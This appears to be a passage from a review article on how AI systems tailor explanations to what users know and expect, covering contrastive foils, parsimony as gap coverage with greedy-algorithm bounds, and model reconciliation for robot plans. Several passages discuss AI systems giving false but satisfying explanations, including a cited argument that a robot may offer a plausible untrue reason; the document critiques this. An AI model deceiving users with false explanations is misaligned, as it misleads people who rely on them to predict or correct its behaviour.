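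The researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on the unaided choices of laypeople. The expert model recommended pilates for Natalie, and the lay model predicted resistance training, which became the foil. The program then scored both exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, using the expert's weights, and subtracted the foil's scores from those for pilates, so a positive difference favoured pilates. A language model turned the differences into an explanation that resistance training may build muscle better but pilates does more for flexibility. This explanation left out the intensity of pilates and Natalie's liking for indoor group activities, which an ordinary explanation included.

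The 628 participants answered five questions without help, 14 under one of five conditions, and then five more without help.

| Condition | Correct answers afterwards, adjusted for the first test |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| AI with ordinary explanations | 39% |
| AI with a random foil | 41% |
| AI with the participant's own choice as the foil | 43% |
| AI with a predicted foil | 47% |

People learned significantly more with a predicted foil than with ordinary explanations. They also learned more than with a random foil, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), so the study gives better evidence for contrasting two options than for choosing the right foil. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was fairly sensible here. They predicted the average person's answer, although answers varied widely, and they suspect that modelling each individual would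 help more.

Participants who first had to choose learned about as much as those with a predicted foil, but they felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI. This is a drawback of asking, though it may also come partly from the program then telling them why their answer was worse.

Spillner and colleagues propose a way to do without the foil. For each fact or rule behind its decisions, the robot records any evidence that its owner shares it. A fact she told the robot gets three stars, one she is known to have observed gets two, and one she has agreed with gets one. When she asks "why?", the robot states whatever has the fewest stars. For example, if she has been in the kitchen and has seen the robot store large items elsewhere, but has given no sign of knowing how cool the patio is, the robot mentions the patio. Spillner and colleagues haven't tested this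 on users, and they acknowledge that several facts may have no stars. The robot would then need another way to choose between them.

### What is normal

When a system has no information about a user, it can assume that the user expected whatever normally happens. Hilton, drawing on the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, illustrates this with a train crash. The train would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent, but people cite the bent rail as the cause. The train usually runs at that speed with that load and doesn't crash, so only the rail differs from the normal case.

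Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, called this the abnormal conditions focus model and tested it with two experiments. In one story, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing. Participants learned that he almost always trips over her, that he trips over almost every other partner, and that almost everyone else trips over Linda. They concluded that there was something special about both Ralph and Linda. In another story, Sally buys something in a supermarket. She almost always buys something there and in other supermarkets, and so does almost everyone else. Participants said that nothing special about Sally, the shop or the occasion explained the purchase.

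The two stories gave the same pattern of information. Neither described what other people do with other partners or in other supermarkets, so participants used what they already knew. People usually buy something in a supermarket, so nothing about Sally needs explaining. But most dancers don't trip over most of their partners, so Ralph and Linda both stand out as clumsy.

What counts as normal also depends on the listener. Suppose the rail had been bent for months and drivers had always slowed down for it. A passenger who didn't know this would need to hear about the rail, while a track engineer who already knew would want to know why this train was going so fast. Hilton also notes that scientists tend to ask why things happen the way they normally do, so mentioning only what is unusual would not answer their question.

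A bank can compare an applicant with the average of all its applicants, but she doesn't see the other applications. Her friends shaped her expectations, and having three loans may be common among them even if it is rare among the bank's applicants.

### When the output is not what people expected

An obvious design would explain why the system chose an output when the user expected it, and why it chose that output instead of another when she didn't. The first type of explanation is called factual and the second counterfactual. Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, tested this idea by showing 181 participants the outputs of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, with explanations of these two types.

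Factual explanations suited outputs that people expected. When the output was unexpected, neither factual nor counterfactual explanations seemed appropriate, although the counterfactual ones appeared to contain at least some of what people needed. Riveiro and Thill found this somewhat surprising, given the strong support for contrastive explanations in social science.

In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022), Riveiro and Thill then asked people what explanations they would want. One group chose from a list of explanation types and another answered in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one. When it didn't, the group with the list agreed less about what they wanted, and the free-text answers leaned slightly towards a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's internal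 workings produced the output.

The format may have contributed to this difference. *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) lists the categories as factual, counterfactual, hybrid, other information and no explanation. If participants saw only those, anyone who wanted to know how the program worked had to choose "other information". The free-text group also had only 55 people, so its slight preference is weak evidence.

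According to Riveiro's slides, the 2021 study's hypothesis about counterfactual explanations concerned *incorrect* predictions, which makes its result less puzzling. Someone who sees a program put a sports report under "politics" already knows why it belongs under "sport", and probably wants to know what went wrong. The refused applicant's case is different because the bank has applied its rule correctly and the mistake is hers. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about outputs that are surprising but right. In the exercise study, where the AI was right 71% of the time, contrastive explanations did help people learn, though learning is also a different measure from what people say they want.

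Interviews for *EUCA* (2021) suggest that when an AI contradicts people, they may not know whether they or the AI is wrong. Most participants wanted an explanation so that they could either reject the AI's answer or revise their own. Many asked for a list of the features it had relied on. Some who felt sure of their own judgment might lose trust in it and not look at the explanation.

*How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations*, from Jönköping University, describes a project led by Riveiro in which how to model expectations is still an open question. It also says earlier studies have shown that people want an explanation of unexpected behaviour to address what they expected. That claim goes further than the 2021 and 2022 results, which show that expectations matter but not that people are satisfied when an explanation contrasts the output with what they expected.

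### Learning which steps surprise people

A planning system could work out what a user expects by running its planner on her model of the task, but it seldom has access to that model. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) instead learn from earlier users which steps people find inexplicable and which messages change their minds.

The main example is a warehouse robot that carries boxes to a chute. It visits a docking station to recharge, but it also has to take any fragile box there for inspection. A new employee sees it detour to the station with a full battery and can't tell why. Asking her to point to the odd step may not reveal what she has misunderstood. If the robot had instead gone to recharge and she wrongly believed its battery was full, telling her that the station charges batteries would not help.

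To train the predictor, the system gives people some messages about the task and shows them the robot's movements. They label each step as explicable or inexplicable. A decision tree then learns to predict the label from the robot's situation, its action and the messages the person has read. With the predictor, the system chooses the set of messages that minimises

cost of the messages + *α* × number of steps the user would still find inexplicable,

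where *α* sets how much confusion matters compared with length. Suppose each message costs 1, *α* is 2, and one step is puzzling. Saying nothing scores 2. One message that clears up the step scores 1, and adding another brings the score back to 2, so the system sends one.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with 45 people recruited online, who all learned the same basic facts about the warehouse. The tree trained on their labels scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training. It predicted that the detour would puzzle people at first, and that they would accept it after one message, "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1". The formal method would also have told them that this box was fragile, which they could infer from the detour.

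The high score should be read with caution because Sreedharan and colleagues don't report what share of steps people labelled inexplicable. If it was small, a predictor that always answered "explicable" would also score well. They also left out seven participants who found nothing inexplicable before any explanation, so they trained the tree only on people who were surprised. The study doesn't show whether the tree could identify people who weren't. The method also assumes that new users resemble the earlier ones. For a mixed population, they suggest training a separate predictor for each group and working out which group a user belongs to.

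The predictor learns only whether a message makes a step seem reasonable, and a false message could do that too. Sreedharan and colleagues call this similarity between useful explanations and lies "rather troubling". A system that uses their method therefore needs a separate guarantee that every message on its list is true.

### News that fits what people believe

Sokol and Flach want explanations to be both novel and coherent with what the user believes. These aims conflict less often than it seems. The cool patio is new information to the owner who expected the hallway, but it fits everything else she believes about cakes and fridges. The aims conflict seriously when new information requires someone to give up a belief, as when the applicant learns that a store card is a loan.

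A system can reduce the conflict by asking the user to change as few beliefs as possible. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that people would rather update a few beliefs than replace their whole picture of a task. The system can also begin with what the user has right, as the exercise program did by acknowledging that resistance training may build more muscle. For example, the bank could tell the applicant that she is right about the car loan and the student loan, and then add that her store card also counts.

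*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) argues that, for something like a service robot, an explanation the user is likely to understand or accept may be better than the true one, if it is plausible enough wherever she is likely to see the behaviour. A false explanation might do little harm if she only wants to feel comfortable around the robot. But if she uses it to predict or correct what the robot does, it will mislead her as soon as conditions change. For example, if the robot puts a cake outside to keep it cool but tells its owner that it did so to keep the kitchen tidy, she may leave the next cake in the warm hallway.

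User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation taught people anything. In the exercise study, feeling competent did not correlate with learning, and people who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less. People also differed in how much they gained from seeing an alternative. Among those given a predicted foil, people who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking later answered 52% of questions correctly, compared with 42% for low scorers.

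### The expected outcome for an unexpected reason

Like the applicant who blames her refusal on her age, a doctor can correctly predict a program's output but be wrong about the reason for it. Suppose she expects a diagnosis of pneumonia because the patient has a fever, and the program gives that diagnosis because of a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its X-rays. She has no reason to ask for an explanation, although the real one would show her that she shouldn't rely on the program. An explanation that fitted her beliefs by mentioning only the fever would make matters worse. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns of this kind of overtrust, in which a doctor follows flawed advice because its explanation agrees with her mental model, even though the AI's model does not.

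A user model can also become wrong when the user agrees with the system's action for a different reason. Spillner and colleagues' robot gives a rule a star when it acts on the rule and its owner doesn't object. Suppose it puts a cake in the fridge because of the icing, and she approves because she puts every cake in the fridge. The robot now has evidence that she shares its icing rule. When it leaves a plain cake on the table and she asks why, it will be less likely to mention the icing rule, which she has never heard of.

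To catch such cases, a system has to ask the user for her reason as well as her prediction, and it should ask before it explains. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* notes that people who have read an explanation may wrongly believe they could have predicted the output, so answers given afterwards would be less reliable.

Correcting every mismatch in reasons would give users too many explanations they didn't ask for. A system can sensibly limit corrections to cases where the user's reason would lead her to do something that the real reason would not. The applicant who blames her age may wait until she is thirty to apply again, which won't help if she still has three loans open, so the bank should tell her the real reason. An applicant who thinks she has "too much debt" may try to pay a little off each loan when she needs to close one completely, so the bank should correct her too. But if she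 already plans to repay the store card in full, her plan will work even though her reason is slightly wrong, and the bank doesn't need to correct her.

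## How can the fewest statements fill the most knowledge gaps?

A bank that has worked out what the loan applicant knows and expects still has to decide what to tell her. It usually has more true and relevant statements than she will read, and several may fill the same gap in her knowledge. Under the parsimony principle, the bank should fill the most gaps with the fewest statements, but the principle doesn't include a method for finding those statements.

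### Where the principle came from

Sokol and Flach cite five earlier works for their wording of the principle. One of them, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), describes EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages into folders by topic. It shows users which words led to each decision, so that they can correct it. Kulesza and colleagues wanted its explanations to be sound (everything in them is true) and complete (nothing important is left out). They balanced these aims against a third principle, "But Don't Overwhelm".

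Kulesza and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a model that uses 10,000 features. An explanation could mention only the ten that matter most for each prediction, but it would then omit information the model uses. In an earlier study, the people who received the most complete explanations had built the best mental models. For EluciDebug, the researchers therefore simplified the model instead of leaving information out of the explanation. They chose a type of classifier that is easy to explain and limited the words it could consider, so even a complete explanation was fairly short. A bank could do the same only if it were willing to use simpler rules for lending.

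EluciDebug increased participants' understanding of the system by 52% compared with a version without explanations, and participants corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. But the experiment tested the whole design, so it doesn't show how much the limit on length contributed.

Kulesza and colleagues were concerned with how much a user can take in, whatever she already knows. Sokol and Flach made the parsimony principle depend on the user by adding the word "gaps", but they gave no procedure for finding the gaps or choosing the statements. They also filled in their checklist for LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to a complex model's behaviour on similar cases. For LIME, parsimony means using fewer features, or listing the top few words for and against a result. According to the checklist, LIME's explanations can't be personalised, so every reader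 gets the same short list.

They also mention that short explanations can be used to reveal less about the model to someone who might want to copy it. A bank could therefore call a letter parsimonious when its brevity mainly protects the bank.

Later definitions of parsimony mostly omit the user's knowledge gaps. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) calls for "only the most relevant facts". *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, restricts parsimony to conciseness, which a researcher can measure without involving users.

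*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites Sokol and Flach's phrase, but it counts the images each explanation covers rather than the knowledge gaps it fills. For most of the behaviours it examined, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts also tended to cover more images than longer ones. This may be partly because fewer images contain all the concepts in a longer explanation. For example, more images contain wheels than contain wheels, a windscreen and a road.

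### Treating gaps as things to cover

One way to make the principle exact is to treat it as a coverage problem, although Sokol and Flach don't propose this. The explainer lists the user's knowledge gaps, notes which of them each available statement would fill, and looks for a small set of statements that fills as many as possible.

| Statement | Gaps it fills |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
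| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

An obvious procedure, which computer scientists call greedy, is to take the statement that fills the most gaps, then the one that fills the most of those remaining, and so on. Here it takes C first, because C fills four gaps. Gaps 1 and 6 remain, and no single statement fills both, so it has to add A and B. It ends with three statements, although A and B alone would have filled all six gaps.

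If the user already knows 2 and 3, A fills only gap 1, C fills two gaps and B fills three. The same procedure picks B, then A, and stops. Writing the general explanation first and then deleting what this user knew would still leave all three statements, with only A and C a little shorter. The explainer should therefore consult the user model before choosing statements, because editing a finished text may leave in a statement the user doesn't need.

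"The most gaps with the fewest arguments" also sets two goals that can conflict. C alone fills four gaps, while A and B together fill six. To choose between them, the explainer has to decide how many more filled gaps would justify the effort of reading one more statement.

| Cost of reading a statement, measured in gaps | Best choice | Gaps filled |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | A and B | 6 |
| Between 2 and 4 | C | 4 |
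| More than 4 | Say nothing | 0 |

C is the best single statement but is not in the best pair. A system that ranks its statements once and prints as many as will fit, as in a list of the top few words, will therefore sometimes miss the best set. The warehouse robot system of Sreedharan and colleagues avoids this by scoring whole sets of messages.

### How far the greedy procedure can fall short

If the explainer decides in advance how many statements to use, the greedy procedure fills at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the gaps that the best choice would fill. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved a general version of this result in 1978.

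The proof is short. Suppose the limit is *k* statements and the best *k* statements fill *N* gaps between them. At least one of those statements must fill *N*/*k* gaps or more. The greedy procedure takes the statement that fills the most, so its first choice does at least as well, and its shortfall from *N* is then at most *N*(1 − 1/*k*). The best *k* statements could still make up this shortfall between them, so one of them must make up at least 1/*k* of it, and the next greedy choice again does at least as well. Each step therefore multiplies the shortfall by 1 − 1/*k* or less. After *k* steps, the shortfall is at most

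*N*(1 − 1/*k*)^*k*,

which is always less than *N*/*e*, or about 37% of *N*.

For two statements, the formula guarantees 75%. In the example, the procedure picks C and then either A or B, which fills five of the six gaps (83%).

A guarantee of 63% is weak for an explanation, since the missing 37% could include the most important gap. Many explainers don't need the greedy procedure anyway. A computer can quickly check all 230,300 ways to choose four statements from 50. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four from 1,000, so a shortcut becomes more attractive.

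### When one statement depends on another

The proof assumes diminishing returns. A statement may fill fewer gaps once the user has heard others, because they overlap, but it must never fill more. Explanations often break this assumption. For example, hearing that a store card counts as a loan helps the applicant understand the refusal only once she knows about the three-loan rule. Hilton's example of the hungry man with money in his pocket works the same way.

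Suppose the explainer can use two of four statements. P is a definition that fills no gap by itself. Q fills six gaps, but only for someone who has heard P. D and E fill one gap each. Since neither P nor Q fills a gap alone, the greedy procedure chooses D and E and fills two gaps instead of six. If Q filled 100 gaps, the procedure would still choose D and E, filling only 2% of what was possible. The 63% guarantee therefore no longer holds, and no other fixed percentage can replace it.

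One remedy is to treat P and Q as a package, which fills more gaps per statement (three) than D or E. This gets harder when packages overlap. Once the explainer has chosen P, any other useful statement that depends on P requires one fewer extra statement, so the explainer has to recalculate after every choice. Some tests of language-model assistants represent such dependencies as a graph. The explainer must also put P before Q, and coverage alone doesn't determine the order.

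### Unequal gaps and unequal sentences

Some gaps matter more than others. The applicant could waste a year because she doesn't know that her store card counts, but she loses little by not knowing when the bank introduced its rule. The explainer can give each gap a weight and choose the statements that fill the gaps with the largest total weight. The 63% guarantee still holds, because the proof doesn't require the gaps to have equal weights.

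The weights can also reflect doubt about what the user knows. In the six-gap example, suppose all gaps matter equally and the system assigns probability *p* to the user already knowing 2, and the same probability to her knowing 3. C is then worth 4 − 2*p* on average and B is worth 3, so the greedy procedure should start with B when *p* is above one half. A system can therefore change what it says first on fairly weak evidence, even if it would need much stronger evidence to leave a fact out altogether.

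Statements also differ in length, so a system with limited space might choose those with the most value per word, but the result can be far from the best. Suppose the limit is 20 words, and the choice is between a two-word statement worth 4 and a 20-word statement worth 20. The system chooses the short one because it has twice the value per word, and then the long one no longer fits. To guard against this, the system can compare its result with the best single statement that fits and keep whichever is worth more. With diminishing returns, this achieves at least about 32% of the best possible value.

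Coverage is no help in choosing between statements that fill the same gaps at the same length. For example, a bank could blame the refusal on any one of the applicant's three loans, since repaying any of them would remove the obstacle. Sokol and Flach suggest naming the most recent loan, because people find recent events more natural as causes. That may work for someone who knows she has three loans, but this applicant doesn't realise the store card counts as one of them, so she needs to hear about it regardless of when she got it.

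Coverage also ignores anything in a statement that doesn't fill a gap. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) defines a score for instructions that accounts for this extra content. The speaker needs to say everything she knows about the task except what the conversation has already settled. The score divides the needed content that an instruction includes by everything it either included or needed to include, so padding and omissions both lower it. C alone would score 4/6 for a user with all six gaps. The paper predicts that people who follow padded or incomplete instructions will get a result that is not quite correct, while those who follow false or irrelevant instructions will fail outright.

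### What the user can work out

So far, each statement has filled only the gaps on its own list, but a user can fill others by reasoning about what she reads. Paris and Mittal (1994), in *Flexible Generation*, say that a text should leave out whatever the user already knows, can easily infer or can't understand. They applied this to descriptions of complicated physical objects and to documentation for programming languages.

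The loan applicant knows that she has a car loan, a student loan and a store card. The table shows what she could learn from two further statements.

| What the bank tells her | What she can now know | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses anyone with three open loans | The rule | 1 |
| A store card counts as a loan | That the card counts, and that she has three loans | 2 |
| Both | The rule, that the card counts, that she has three loans, and why the bank refused her | 4 |

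If the bank gives her both statements, it doesn't need to add that she has three loans or that this is why it refused her. But she learns one fact from the rule if she doesn't yet know about the card, and two if she does. Inference therefore breaks the assumption of diminishing returns, as prerequisites do, so a system that leaves facts for users to infer can't rely on the 63% guarantee.

The system also has to predict which conclusions the user will reach. One approach uses logic alone. Saarland University's *The Maxim of Quantity* describes a test that counts an utterance as informative only if the preceding discourse doesn't already imply it. A theorem prover can run this test, but the test removes too much, including the host's reminder in Walker's radio dialogue that the caller wasn't eligible.

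An explainer needs a model of the inferences that a particular user is likely to make. Zukerman and McConachy's *Generating Concise Discourse that Addresses a User's Inferences* (1993) describes a program with such a model, which planned explanations of high-school algebra. The program applied rules of inference backwards from a fact that the student should learn, to find statements that would lead her to it, and then forwards from those statements, to predict what else she would conclude. It left out what she already knew and preferred the more concise of the plans that worked.

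The forward direction matters because some of the conclusions will be wrong. A student who learns that 2(*x* + *y*) equals 2*x* + 2*y* may decide that (*x* + *y*)² equals *x*² + *y*². Simple coverage would count only the gap that the statement filled. A planner that predicts the mistake can add a sentence to prevent it, or choose a different statement. When the applicant reads that her store card counts as a loan, she may start to worry that her phone contract does too. If the bank expects this and phone contracts don't count, it should tell her so, even though she had no question about them before she read the letter.

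Horacek (1997), in *A Model for Adapting Explanations to the User's Likely Inferences*, also tried to predict what a user would infer from her knowledge and the context, so that an explanation could leave it out. These inferences include some that don't follow logically. If a bank writes, "We refused your application because you have three loans open," most readers will infer a rule against having three. The sentence doesn't logically imply that rule, because the bank might have objected to these particular loans, or its limit might be one. The difference matters to an applicant who wants to know whether repaying one loan would be enough, so the bank should tell her the rule.

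This makes the choice harder than picking from a list of known facts. The system needs to estimate how likely the user is to know something or work it out, which depends on the rest of the text. For example, the applicant is much more likely to count her loans correctly if the letter mentions the store card next to the rule than two paragraphs later.

### When the shortest explanation means nothing to the user

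Leaving out what the user can't understand, Paris and Mittal's other condition, may make an explanation longer. In *From Explanations to Intelligible Explanations*, Coste-Marquis and Marquis give the example of Abraham, who sees distant objects as a blur and assumes he has myopia, or short sight. His doctor suspects Marfan syndrome, a hereditary disease Abraham has never heard of. The shortest explanation, "Marfan syndrome", would be enough for another doctor, but Abraham wouldn't understand it.

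Their solution is to project the explanation onto the user's vocabulary. The doctor starts with a list of the terms that Abraham understands, which here are "myopia", "blurred vision" and "hereditary disease". She then works out everything that follows from the diagnosis and keeps what she can express in those terms. In the example, she knows two things:

- Marfan syndrome causes blurred vision and an unusual thumb position called the thumb sign, and it is hereditary.
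- Myopia causes blurred vision and is not hereditary.

From the diagnosis, she can conclude that Abraham has blurred vision, the thumb sign and a hereditary disease. Myopia would not be hereditary, so she can also rule it out. (The example simplifies the medicine, because people with Marfan syndrome are often short-sighted.) She leaves out "Marfan syndrome" and "thumb sign", and tells him that he has blurred vision and a hereditary disease, and that it isn't myopia.

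Logicians call the step of dropping a term *forgetting*. To forget a term *x* in a formula *φ*, they replace *φ* with

*φ* with *x* true, or *φ* with *x* false.

The result contains no *x* but keeps every consequence of *φ* that doesn't involve it.

The doctor can then shorten the result by removing any statement that follows from the others and what Abraham already knows. She can leave out the blurred vision because he told her about it. If he also knows that myopia isn't hereditary, he can rule it out once he hears that his disease is hereditary. She then only needs to say "You have a hereditary disease" instead of all three statements. Coste-Marquis and Marquis connect this step with Grice's maxim of quantity.

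Projection can lose information, however. This statement tells Abraham something important about his condition, but he can't work out from it that he has Marfan syndrome. It also doesn't explain his blurred vision, because nothing in the doctor's knowledge leads from "hereditary disease" to that symptom. The answer to his question was in the term she dropped. He loses nothing when a term has an exact translation. For example, if he asks what the thumb sign is, she can say that his thumb is longer and more flexible than usual.

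A technical term can also stand for a great deal, so replacing it may take many words. Coste-Marquis and Marquis point out that, in the worst case, the projected explanation grows exponentially with the size of the original problem. A short explanation in unfamiliar terms may thus become too long for the user to follow. They suggest that the explainer could approximate the projected explanation, though it would lose some of its power to explain. Another option is to teach the term. "Marfan syndrome" and a one-sentence definition would probably serve Abraham better than any list of consequences, since he will hear the name again at every appointment.

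The account of what projection adds for the user assumes that she may know less than the explainer but believes nothing false. It therefore doesn't fit the loan applicant. The word "loan" is in her vocabulary, so the method would keep "you have three loans open" unchanged, and she would still count two.

### Leaving steps out of a plan

Research on instructions gives some evidence that people can fill in what an explainer omits. A computer's plan for a task may list every small step, and a person reading them all would probably lose track. Young's *Using Plan Reasoning in the Generation of Plan Descriptions* treats an incomplete description as a planning problem for the hearer to solve. For example, someone told "Take the 9.40 to York and meet Priya at the museum" will work out that they have to buy a ticket and find their way from the station. But York has several museums, so the hearer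 may plan a trip to the wrong one.

Young (1999), in *Using Grice's maxim of Quantity to select the content of plan descriptions*, decides what a description can leave out by predicting how the hearer will complete it. The method assumes that she will complete it much as a planning program would, and it models the kinds of plan she prefers and the limits on how much reasoning she can do. Modelling those limits drops one of the assumptions that Walker objected to, that people draw every conclusion available to them. The system generates candidate descriptions and tests them, so it could find that "the museum" is too vague and "the railway museum" is enough.

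Young then had people carry out tasks using instructions from his system or from other methods. *Cooperative Plan Identification* (1999) reports that people who followed his system's concise instructions made fewer errors and achieved a higher percentage of their goals. This is stronger evidence than clarity ratings because it measures how well people performed. It supports his way of choosing what to omit, but it doesn't show that shorter instructions are better in general.

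Kulesza and colleagues found that people learned most from the most complete explanations, which may seem to conflict with this result. The difference probably lies in what people could work out for themselves. Someone who knows how to travel by train can fill in the missing steps of a journey, but nobody can work out the other 9,990 features of a classifier from a list of ten. An explainer that needs to save space should therefore first leave out what the user can work out, even if some of it is more important than what remains.

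Explanations also give users fewer chances to notice a wrong guess. A traveller who goes to the wrong museum will find out when Priya isn't there, but an applicant who misreads the bank's letter may not find out for years.

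## How does a planning system explain only what the user's model lacks?

An explainer needs a list of the gaps in the user's knowledge before it can fill the most gaps with the fewest statements. A planning system can make this list by comparing its own model of a task with its estimate of the user's model. It can then run its planner on that estimate to see which gaps made the user expect a different plan.

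Suppose an office robot carries a parcel across the building through the lobby, which takes 8 minutes. A new employee expected it to use the corridor, which would take 5. She lacks three facts:

- *a*: Builders have blocked the corridor.
- *b*: There is a third route, by lift, which would take 6 minutes.
- *c*: The lift is under repair.

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) use the term "model reconciliation problem" for the task of choosing what to tell the user. Earlier planning systems mostly explained a plan in terms of their own model, an approach the paper compares to a soliloquy. A robot that did this might tell the user that the lobby leads to the far side of the building, which she already knows.

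### A plan that is best in only one model

A planning model contains a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions, each with a cost, preconditions and effects. Let *M*ᴿ be the robot's model and *M*ᴴ its estimate of the user's. *C*(*π*, *M*) is the cost of plan *π* in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal. The robot needs to explain *π* when

*C*(*π*, *M*ᴿ) = *C*\*(*M*ᴿ), but *C*(*π*, *M*ᴴ) > *C*\*(*M*ᴴ).

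In the robot's model of the office, the lobby is the lowest-cost route, at 8. In the employee's model, the lobby also has a cost of 8, but the corridor has a cost of 5.

An explanation is a set of changes to the user's model, *M*ᴴ, each of which makes one detail agree with the robot's model, *M*ᴿ. The changes must reduce the difference in cost between the robot's plan and the lowest-cost plan in the user's model. The explanation is complete if that difference becomes zero. With three facts to tell or leave out, the robot has eight options.

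| What the robot tells her | Route she then expects | Does the lobby look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Corridor (5) | No |
| *a* | Lobby (8) | Yes |
| *b* | Corridor (5) | No |
| *c* | Corridor (5) | No |
| *a* and *b* | Lift (6) | No |
| *a* and *c* | Lobby (8) | Yes |
| *b* and *c* | Corridor (5) | No |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | Lobby (8) | Yes |

Telling her *a* is enough for now. But if she later sees a sign for the lift and learns *b*, the robot's choice will look wrong again, even though everything she has learned is true. Telling her *a* and *c* prevents this.

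Chakraborti and colleagues define four types of explanation, which give different results here.

| Type | What it contains | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | *a*, *b* and *c* |
| Plan patch | Differences in the actions that the plan uses | Nothing |
| Minimally complete | The fewest changes that make the plan optimal | *a* |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest changes that make it optimal and keep it so, whichever other differences she learns about | *a* and *c* |

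The plan patch is empty because she is right about the lobby. Her mistake is about a route the robot didn't take, so a system that only describes its own plan can't correct it.

A visitor who will never see the robot again needs only *a*, while someone who works in the building should hear *a* and *c*. The formal definition treats the changes as independent, but stating one aloud can also convey another. "The lift is under repair" also tells the listener that there is a lift, which does no harm because the same sentence rules it out as an option.

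Unlike the warehouse robot's method, this one also guarantees that the explanation is true, because every change has to agree with the robot's own model. Without that requirement, the office robot could achieve the same result as its two true statements by falsely saying that the lobby takes 4 minutes.

### Finding the differences that matter

To find a minimally complete explanation, the system starts from the user's model and tries each single change, then each pair, and so on. It runs its planner on each resulting model and stops when its own plan is optimal in one of them. To save time, it begins with changes to actions in its own plan or in the plan the user expects. The employee expects the corridor, so the robot tries *a* early and can stop there.

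To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the system searches in the other direction. It starts from its own model, as if it had told the user everything, and looks for the most it could leave out. If the robot leaves out *a*, she expects the corridor. If it leaves out *c*, she expects the lift. It can safely leave out *b*. Any larger omission would include *a* or *c*, so the robot doesn't need to test it, and it tells her *a* and *c*.

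Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems, creating the user's model by deleting random parts of the system's. In problems about stacking blocks and directing a rover, the two models differed in ten places. The minimally complete explanations had one to three statements, and the monotonic ones had one to five. In problems about delivering packages, however, the models differed in five places and four or all five of the differences mattered, so the system could leave out almost nothing. How much a user model shortens an explanation therefore depends on the task as well as the user.

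The search takes much longer as the number of differences between the models grows. For one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, say that most methods still search blindly, level by level. They translate the task into forms of planning that researchers already study. In one, a "leader" picks the explanation and a "follower" checks whether it is valid.

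### How people explain a route

The same group tested these ideas on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), which has the same main title as the first paper. Students were asked to explain a robot's route through a damaged building to a teammate whose map was outdated, by marking changes on that map. Each participant explained 12 routes.

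The researchers told 12 participants only that their explanation should make the teammate see that the route was correct and the best available. Most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Another 10 participants had the same goal but were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can find the short explanation, but they didn't aim for it unprompted. The researchers suggest this was because the full list was fairly short and there was no time pressure.

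This is compatible with the assault study by Slugoski and colleagues, in which speakers left out causes the listener already knew, because the teammate didn't know about any of the changes to the map. Participants seem to have been less concerned with leaving out facts that were new to the teammate but irrelevant to the route.

The study can't show that people would choose to explain by correcting someone's model, because the instructions told participants to mark up the map. Many also added written notes, and they were less confident that map changes were sufficient than that they were necessary. Some compared the route's cost with the cost of the alternatives. Others left out obstacles that the teammate could infer once the robot had got through, which the 2017 method doesn't do.

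In a second experiment, 27 people played a game in which they judged whether a robot's route was optimal or merely workable, and could ask for an explanation. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5. Those who asked were mostly right, whichever type of explanation they saw. For the complete explanations, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the right answer after one was always "optimal", so someone who simply trusted the robot would have scored well. Plan patches are a better test because on some maps they showed only that the route would work, which participants generally noticed.

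A robot can also avoid explaining by doing what people expect. In the game, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5, and explaining them took 2.5 changes to the participant's map. Routes that already looked best on that map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one change. The office robot doesn't have this choice because it can't get through the corridor.

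### Equally short explanations

Sometimes several explanations tie for the shortest. According to the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, a user study found that people value such explanations differently, although the theory treats them as equivalent. The Fetch robot, the main example in the 2017 paper, suggests a possible reason.

Before it moves, the Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. Someone who knows none of this will wonder why it tucks its arm before setting off. "Moving requires a tucked arm" is enough to satisfy him, until he hears that moving also requires a lowered torso. Then he will think that the robot has skipped a step. Two pairs of statements would prevent this:

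- Tucking the arm lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm lowers the torso, and moving requires a tucked arm.

The paper gives the first pair, and both pairs are minimally monotonic by its definition. After hearing the first pair, the user could still ask why the robot didn't just crouch, if crouching costs no more than tucking. The second pair leaves no such doubt, because crouching alone wouldn't tuck the arm. The definition requires only that no plan appears to have a lower cost than the robot's, but a person may also want to know why the robot rejected a plan that appears to have the same cost.

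### Explaining as the plan unfolds

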